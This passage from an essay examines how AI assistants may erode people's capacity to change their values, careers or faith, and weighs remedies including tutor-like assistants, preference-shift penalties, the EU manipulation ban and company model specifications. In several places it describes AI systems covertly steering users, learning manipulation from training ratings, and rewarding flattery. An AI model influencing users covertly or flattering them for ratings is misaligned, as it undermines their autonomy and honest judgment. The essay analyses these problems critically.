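They probably apply best to beliefs, which people largely acquire and pass on in words, and which any number of people can share. Occupations are different because vacancies are limited. If assistants told every school leaver to become a nurse, training places would run out and most would have to do something else. Households depend on the agreement of other people, who may have their own ideas, although a couple who consult the same assistant might both get the same ideas from it.

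A small change in advice could badly damage a rare way of life. Suppose a college needs five students a year to keep a course in thatching open, and usually gets six. If assistants seldom mention thatching and two of the six choose something else, the course closes and nobody can choose it any more. Losing two students would make no visible difference to a nursing course. The loss of a rare occupation would hardly change average similarity, and Schaeffer and colleagues likewise recommend measures that are more sensitive to rare answers than averages are.

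To measure this directly, researchers could give randomly chosen schools an AI assistant for careers advice a few years before other schools. They would count both the occupations each pupil seriously considered and the different occupations a school's pupils eventually entered, because one number could rise while the other fell. They would need to report results for remote schools and closed communities separately, since an assistant may widen pupils' options most there. Ten years later, they could ask the same people about their faiths and households.

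## What would protect the capacity to change direction for oneself

An assistant can influence people without their noticing, as it did with the manager who lost his ambition over a year of slightly warmer replies. It can give such good advice that people stop using their own judgment. And if it gives millions of people similar advice, they may consider too few ways of life. Philosophers, companies and legislators have proposed remedies, but most work much better against one of these threats than against the others.

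### An assistant modelled on a tutor

The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks people face a dilemma. Modern life gives them more decisions than they can manage, so anyone who refuses AI's help may become ineffective. But if AI systems frame all their choices, they may live by a kind of "autocomplete for life". He doesn't think nudging solves this. Everyone who buys cigarettes sees the same warning label, so people can debate it. If an AI system nudges each person differently, people have no shared experience to object to together, and the public will struggle to hold the designers to account.

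Koralus would build assistants that behave like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure a student knows the main views and questions on a subject, and helps her work out what she thinks. A beginner may finish the course without learning what the tutor believes. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is true belief held for a good reason. The tutor asks about someone who checks the time at noon on a watch that, unknown to him, stopped at twelve. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people would say he doesn't know the time, so the student will probably give up her theory. The tutor asked the question, but the student changed her mind by her own standards, so Koralus counts the change as hers.

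In his terms, a person's judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning) if it would stay the same whatever suitable questions she considered. She need not consider them, but she has to respond if they come up. A man who has stocked his fridge with care can eat whatever he finds in it, because he would probably choose the same food after thinking about his health. A delivery app that flashes up the most popular dish in his area leaves all his options open, but it may make him order something in a hurry that he would not have chosen on reflection. Mill's delight in Wordsworth, which survived his habit of analysis, would pass this test, but the love for his country's leader that a prisoner learns through hunger probably wouldn't.

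Koralus says such an assistant should help people reach equilibrium with as little mental effort as possible. It should work from the questions that matter to the user and to the communities she wants to join, and he calls a structured set of such questions an "inquiry complex". Because the assistant would be involved in central parts of people's lives, he wants privacy strict enough to protect freedom of thought, which he thinks requires a higher standard than freedom of expression does. The assistant must also resist attackers who try to plant instructions in it. Users should own and control their assistants, so that no company or government can alter the assistants without permission or cut off access to them. Assistants should also learn from users and from each other where users allow it, compete in an open market, and have parts that people can replace as the technology improves.

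The proposal helps most with unused judgment, because the user has to answer the questions herself. The Turkish trial gives it modest support, since the tutor that gave hints neither harmed nor improved students' exam results. But Koralus also wants to save people mental effort, which is in tension with Mill's view that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. If an assistant arranged a person's surroundings so that her first answer was nearly always a good one, she would have little reason to question it. Koralus could reply, much as Sunstein does about delegation, that she would then have more energy for the few questions that deserve it.

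The proposal does less about influence that people can't see. Koralus admits that questions can be used to manipulate people and that a sophist can look like a philosopher. Someone who hears "are you sure your husband respects you?" every evening may start to doubt it without ever hearing a false statement. Koralus concludes that the assistant must be seeking the truth, but a user has no easy way to tell whether it is. Even an honest tutor steers a little. Koralus says that the tutor's own opinion guides the choice of questions, and that the tutor will at least raise the ones they think that opinion answers best. A student has other tutors and can read their opponents, but a person with one assistant may hear only its questions.

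Koralus cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues as an early sign that AI could do this job. In it, conversations with an AI system durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But that system argued for a conclusion, so the experiment does not show that questions alone would change people's beliefs, or that the new beliefs would be their own.

The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that algorithms act as "thought partners" that bring people closer to what they would choose if they applied their most considered judgment to all the available information. This is a good aim for choosing a mortgage. But a lawyer thinking of becoming a nurse may have no single considered choice to get closer to, since her judgment may depend on which life she has been leading. Koralus's version works better in her case, because a tutor and a student can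 both reach equilibrium and still disagree.

### Seeing the influence and being able to leave

The Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* takes its title from Mill's contrast between a machine and a growing tree. The Institute objects to systems that learn what people want from what they do, because people's behaviour shows who they have been, not who they are trying to become. It also does not think people can solve the problem by telling a system what they would like to like. Someone who asks for more arthouse films will get them, but may not change as a result.

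It therefore suggests that an assistant should make its influence visible, show people the paths they did not take, and introduce them to unfamiliar things. People should in practice be able to leave, through what the Institute calls "portability and contestability", which I take to mean that they can carry their data elsewhere and challenge what the system does. Any change that may affect their higher-order commitments, the ones that govern their other wants, should also need their approval. An assistant could point out when two of a person's commitments conflict.

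Showing users the options an assistant left out is a sensible remedy for narrow advice, because they can seldom notice the omissions themselves. But nobody can list every life the lawyer might lead, so the system still has to choose which alternatives to show. If it shows the same three to everyone who leaves the law, the alternatives themselves will narrow the range of lives people lead.

People can also notice an influence and still follow it. In the experiment with sponsored e-books, the warning and labels helped people notice which books the chatbot was promoting, but did not make them significantly less likely to choose one.

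Being able to leave an assistant is valuable because it lets people compare. The manager could spend a month with a different assistant and see whether his old ambition came back. But his stored profile would describe the contented man the first assistant helped to make, so people should be able to leave their profiles behind as well as take them along. Portability will mainly help people who have kept exercising their judgment, for the reason the Cosmos Institute gave against relying on an opt-out.

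Approval would work well for a change that a system can identify beforehand, such as a plan to raise the subject of someone's marriage. It is harder to apply to slow change, and the manager's year included no single step for him to approve. An assistant could keep dated records of what he said. After six months, it could show him his words about promotion from January and June and ask whether he was happy with the difference. He might still have enough ambition then to object, but after a year he would probably approve.

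A change can be the user's own even if she did not approve it, though. At her parent's bedside, the lawyer came to care about nursing without deciding to. If she had talked to an assistant about those months, it would have been absurd for the assistant to ask her permission before letting her care.

The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* sorts technologies by how much they leave people to do. Some extend what a person can do and leave the judgment to her, some arrange her choices, some imitate her judgment by producing candidate answers, and some act in her place. It finds the last kind most troubling, though it grants that pilots who use autopilot still know how to fly, because their judgment has moved into supervision. This suggests matching the technology to the decision, since a person loses little if a machine reorders her groceries but a great deal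 if it chooses her vocation.

As the Institute recognises, a designer can't fully control whether an AI extends a user's judgment or replaces it, because that also depends on how closely the user examines what the AI provides. Two lawyers could receive the same list of reasons to become a nurse. If one argues with every item and the other resigns the next morning, the list has extended the first lawyer's judgment but replaced the second's.

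### Training and competition

Companies could also stop rewarding systems for changing their users, by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a system shifts someone's taste. In the invented example of the man and his weekly clicks, any penalty above 24 clicks over a hundred weeks would mean the system earned more reward by leaving his taste alone.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that estimates how people's preferences would have developed without the recommender system, then penalises the system for moving those preferences too far from that path. In simulations, the penalised systems avoided manipulation and still kept people interested.

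But some people want to go far from that path. An assistant would be a poor teacher for a student who hopes to love music if training had penalized it for every taste it helped her acquire. An exception for changes the user has asked for would help her but not the lawyer, who never asked. It will also be hard to estimate how anyone would have developed without an assistant once nearly everyone uses one.

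A simpler measure would be to stop choosing between versions of an assistant by how long people spend using them. This would remove one reward for changing people without requiring anyone to decide which changes are good. Other rewards would remain, because users also rate replies and may rate flattery highly.

Competing systems offer another protection, since a person can check one assistant against another. The manager could show a second system a month of the first one's replies and ask whether they lean in any direction. This works only if the two systems differ. Models from different companies have given very similar answers to open-ended requests, and Koralus himself warns that systems with the same training data may share weaknesses. He would also let assistants compete on how well they suit the user's personality, which could reward the ones that agree with her.

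In his market, communities could supply their own sets of questions. A thatchers' guild, a Quaker meeting and a nurses' union would probably disagree about what a newcomer should ask herself, and their questions would add variety that several similar companies might not. But someone who used only her own community's questions might never meet the ones outsiders would ask.

### The European ban on manipulation

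The European Union's AI Act provides some of this protection. Article 5(1)(a) forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort a person's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

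*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, state that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because companies that break it face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

In some ways the ban suits unseen influence well. The Commission applies it to techniques that affect a person's "value- and opinion-formation" without their noticing. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system may learn to manipulate from its training data or from getting good ratings for manipulative replies in training. So the company behind the manager's assistant could not avoid the ban simply by showing that no one had designed the pattern. It might avoid the ban if the manipulation was "merely incidental"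 and the company had taken suitable precautions.

The other conditions are hard to apply to slow drift in a person's values. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, so it would not apply to the version of the manager's story in which the assistant argued openly. In the version where the change went unnoticed, a court would have to find a decision that the assistant had distorted, but the manager stopped applying for promotion without ever making a decision.

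He would also have to show significant harm. Recital 29, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, emphasises serious effects on health and on financial interests. The manager would struggle to show harm to his health, since he sleeps better than he used to. His best claim would be for the salary he might have earned, which has little to do with what went wrong. The recital does mention harms that build up over time, but in connection with systems that exploit vulnerable people.

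The ban could therefore cover gradual influence that leads to a clear loss, such as an AI companion slowly persuading a lonely man to hand over his savings. It probably doesn't treat a change in what someone lives for as a harm in itself. That limit is reasonable, because a court that counted a lost faith as damage would have to rule on whether the faith had been worth keeping.

Authorities have had little time to test the ban. It has applied since February 2025, but the European Commission gives August 2026 as the start date for the rules on enforcing it, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025. The Forum, a research and advocacy group, found that no authority had announced any action under the ban in its first year.

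The European Commission must also consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most member states saw no need yet. In it, the Commission promises to watch AI companions, addictive design and interfaces that trick their users. The evidence included a database of 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly drawn from the news. Slow changes in what a person wants rarely make the news, so this evidence would not reveal the problem even if it were common.

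The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its new bans cover AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). They do not address slow influence on what people want.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Developers have promised more than the law requires. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants its assistant, Claude, to have. Anthropic wants Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, to offer balanced views, and to be wary of promoting its own views. It also tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to Colburn's idea of covert influence,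 but it relies on Claude to notice what it is doing. An assistant that had picked up a slant in training might not feel uncomfortable about its influence.

The constitution also addresses the risk that people leave their own judgment unused. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that people would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code need not get a programming lesson, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get different help. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic also worries that Claude's small influences could add up, and asks it to be careful not to reduce the world's diversity. The constitution is one of the few public commitments that address all of these threats. But endorsement on reflection is a weak safeguard if the assistant has already changed a person's reflections.

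OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. The ban covers psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and stressing some views over others. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' real-world ties, which tells the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. For someone changing direction, this may matter more than balance in the views the assistant presents, since friends and relatives are often the ones who notice the change.

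Both documents state what the companies aim for in training, so a user can't infer from them what her own assistant does. People gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering exchanges with Claude, so a company that trains on such ratings will work against its own promise unless it corrects for them. Outside researchers could test the promises by presenting an assistant with the same personal dilemma as told by people with opposite leanings, and by following real users long enough to see which way they moved.

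### An assistant that favours growth

Suppose an assistant asks each of ten million users once a year whether their work still suits them, and one in two hundred changes occupation as a result. None of them has been deceived, and each may have had good reasons, but 50,000 people a year would change occupation because a company thought the question worth asking. A system that encourages people to grow has already chosen a direction for them. The question also presses a lawyer who is happy in her firm to justify staying, while nobody asks a nurse who left the law to justify leaving.

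Koralus gives a partial answer in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the journal version of his paper. He holds that reaching a judgment that would survive questioning is a natural aim of human reason, so an assistant that helps people do this does not impose a foreign aim on them. He also thinks people need to seek such judgments only weakly. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, has no duty to wonder whether there are lovelier friends at another table. That is sound advice for the diner, but it doesn't settle when an assistant should mention alternatives.

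Philosophers who favour neutrality, such as Rawls and Kymlicka, would want the assistant to protect people's ability to change without favouring any particular use of it. Kymlicka distinguishes neutral effects from neutral reasons. An assistant can't have neutral effects, because both its questions and its silence will influence whether some people change course. It can have neutral reasons if its designers count neither change nor loyalty as a success. The assistant would answer what people ask, inform them equally well about both options, and say where the information is doubtful. Researchers could check this by reversing a question. For example, a woman considering leaving her town should get help as thorough as a man considering moving back to his.

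Neutrality is harder if people lose the ability to question their ends by never using it. Protecting that ability may then mean prompting people to use it, which some will experience as pressure. A designer who wants to be neutral has to choose between protecting the ability and leaving people unprompted, and can't be neutral toward people who see the ability itself as a temptation.

A designer who followed Raz's perfectionism would have the assistant offer worthwhile options. This aim is fairly modest, because if law and nursing are both worthwhile and neither is better, the assistant has no reason to push the lawyer towards either. It could warn her against something worthless, and it could help her keep a way of life that markets are eroding, which Wall also counts as support for autonomy. However, Raz made governments responsible for sustaining good options, and governments answer to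 citizens and can pay for theatres and schools. A company can tell people about monasteries through its assistant, but it can't keep them open. And if one company's idea of a worthwhile life guides advice in a hundred countries, people may come to consider fewer ways of living, even if the company recognises many.

Some people do not want an assistant to ask about their commitments or offer to discuss them. Galston defended the right to live an unexamined life, and Sandel thought that some attachments make people who they are. On this view, an assistant should let people close a subject and should not treat their silence on it as a problem. For example, it should help a monk with his Latin without bringing up his vow. That seems right for an adult who has closed the subject herself. It is much less convincing if an elder has closed it on the phones of everyone in the congregation, or if parents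 have closed it for a fifteen-year-old, whose claim to an open future is in dispute. So a user should always be able to reopen the subject without anyone else finding out.

### Should she leave her church?

Suppose Hannah, who is thirty-two, belongs to a strict church and teaches in its school. Families in the church break off contact with anyone who leaves. She has used an AI assistant to plan her lessons for two years, and now she asks it whether she should leave the church.

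A neutral assistant would first need to find out what she is asking. She may be unhappy with one minister, and another congregation would solve that. She may have stopped believing. Or she may still believe firmly and think her church has misunderstood the faith it teaches. The assistant could then tell her what people who left have gained and regretted, why some people who doubted stayed and were glad they did, and what she would need to know about housing, money and the custody of her children. It would not recommend leaving or staying.

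A perfectionist assistant would consider whether her present life is a good one. If the church gives her friendship, music and useful work, and treats her decently, she would be choosing between worthwhile lives, and the assistant would have no reason to favour leaving. It would make sure she understood that what she lost by leaving would be hard to rebuild. If the elders control her money or beat the children, it would tell her that this is wrong and where to get help. But the assistant knows the church only from what she types on a bad night and from training on text whose authors may well include more people who left a strict church than people who quietly stayed.

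People who want settled lives left alone would object most if an assistant had raised the question before she did. Since she raised it herself, they would want the reply to begin with what she has valued in belonging and to direct her to people who know her. They would not want it to treat her doubt as the start of progress.

Other things she might write separate the approaches more sharply:

| What Hannah writes | Neutral assistant | Perfectionist assistant | Assistant that leaves settled lives alone |
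|---|---|---|---|
| She asks whether to leave | Describes both lives and recommends neither | Recommends leaving only if her present life seems bad | Answers, starting from what she values in the church |
| She is unhappy but does not mention the church | Asks what is wrong without suggesting a cause | Raises the church if it seems to be harming her | Does not bring the church into it |
| She asks for help to stop doubting | Helps, without hiding what supports the doubt | Helps if the life is worthwhile | Helps |

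Hannah's request for help with her doubts is the hardest one for the neutral assistant. Many people would feel more comfortable helping someone overcome guilt at leaving a church than helping Hannah overcome doubts about staying. But if she wants to believe more firmly, she may be like the student who wants to love music, and the assistant can suggest prayers, books and company as it would suggest symphonies to the student. It should not mislead her to remove her doubts, just as it should not mislead someone else to remove their guilt.

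Koralus's tutor draws its questions from the communities that its user wishes to join, but he leaves open what it should ask someone like Hannah, who is still deciding which community that is. Her church would have her ask whether she has prayed about the decision, and what she owes to the people who brought her up. Former members would have her ask what she would believe if she had been born next door. She needs both sets of questions, even though each community might think the other's unsuitable.

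The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for decisions that transform people, cannot be undone, and leave them aware of the life they gave up. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI can give people the appearance of making such a choice while weakening the agency they need to make it. It proposes judging AI systems by whether they protect and cultivate the capacity to choose, which depends on social and institutional support as well as on the person. For example, an assistant could draft Hannah's letter to the elders, find her a flat and calculate her budget within an hour, so that she could leave by morning without having decided to.

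An assistant could slow this down by suggesting a step she can reverse, such as spending a summer with a cousin outside the church. Mill would have approved of such a trial. But if her family would break with her for going at all, she has no reversible way to find out. Waiting would also make it harder to start again, because at forty she would have eight more years of friendships in the church and perhaps more children. The assistant ought to tell her what she would lose by waiting as well as what she might lose by rushing.

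The assistant could also tell her how to reach someone who left and someone who stayed after doubting as she does. Neither will be neutral, but she can question them, compare their answers and see how they live. Leaving will not be a real option, however good the assistant's questions are, unless she also has somewhere to sleep in her first month outside.
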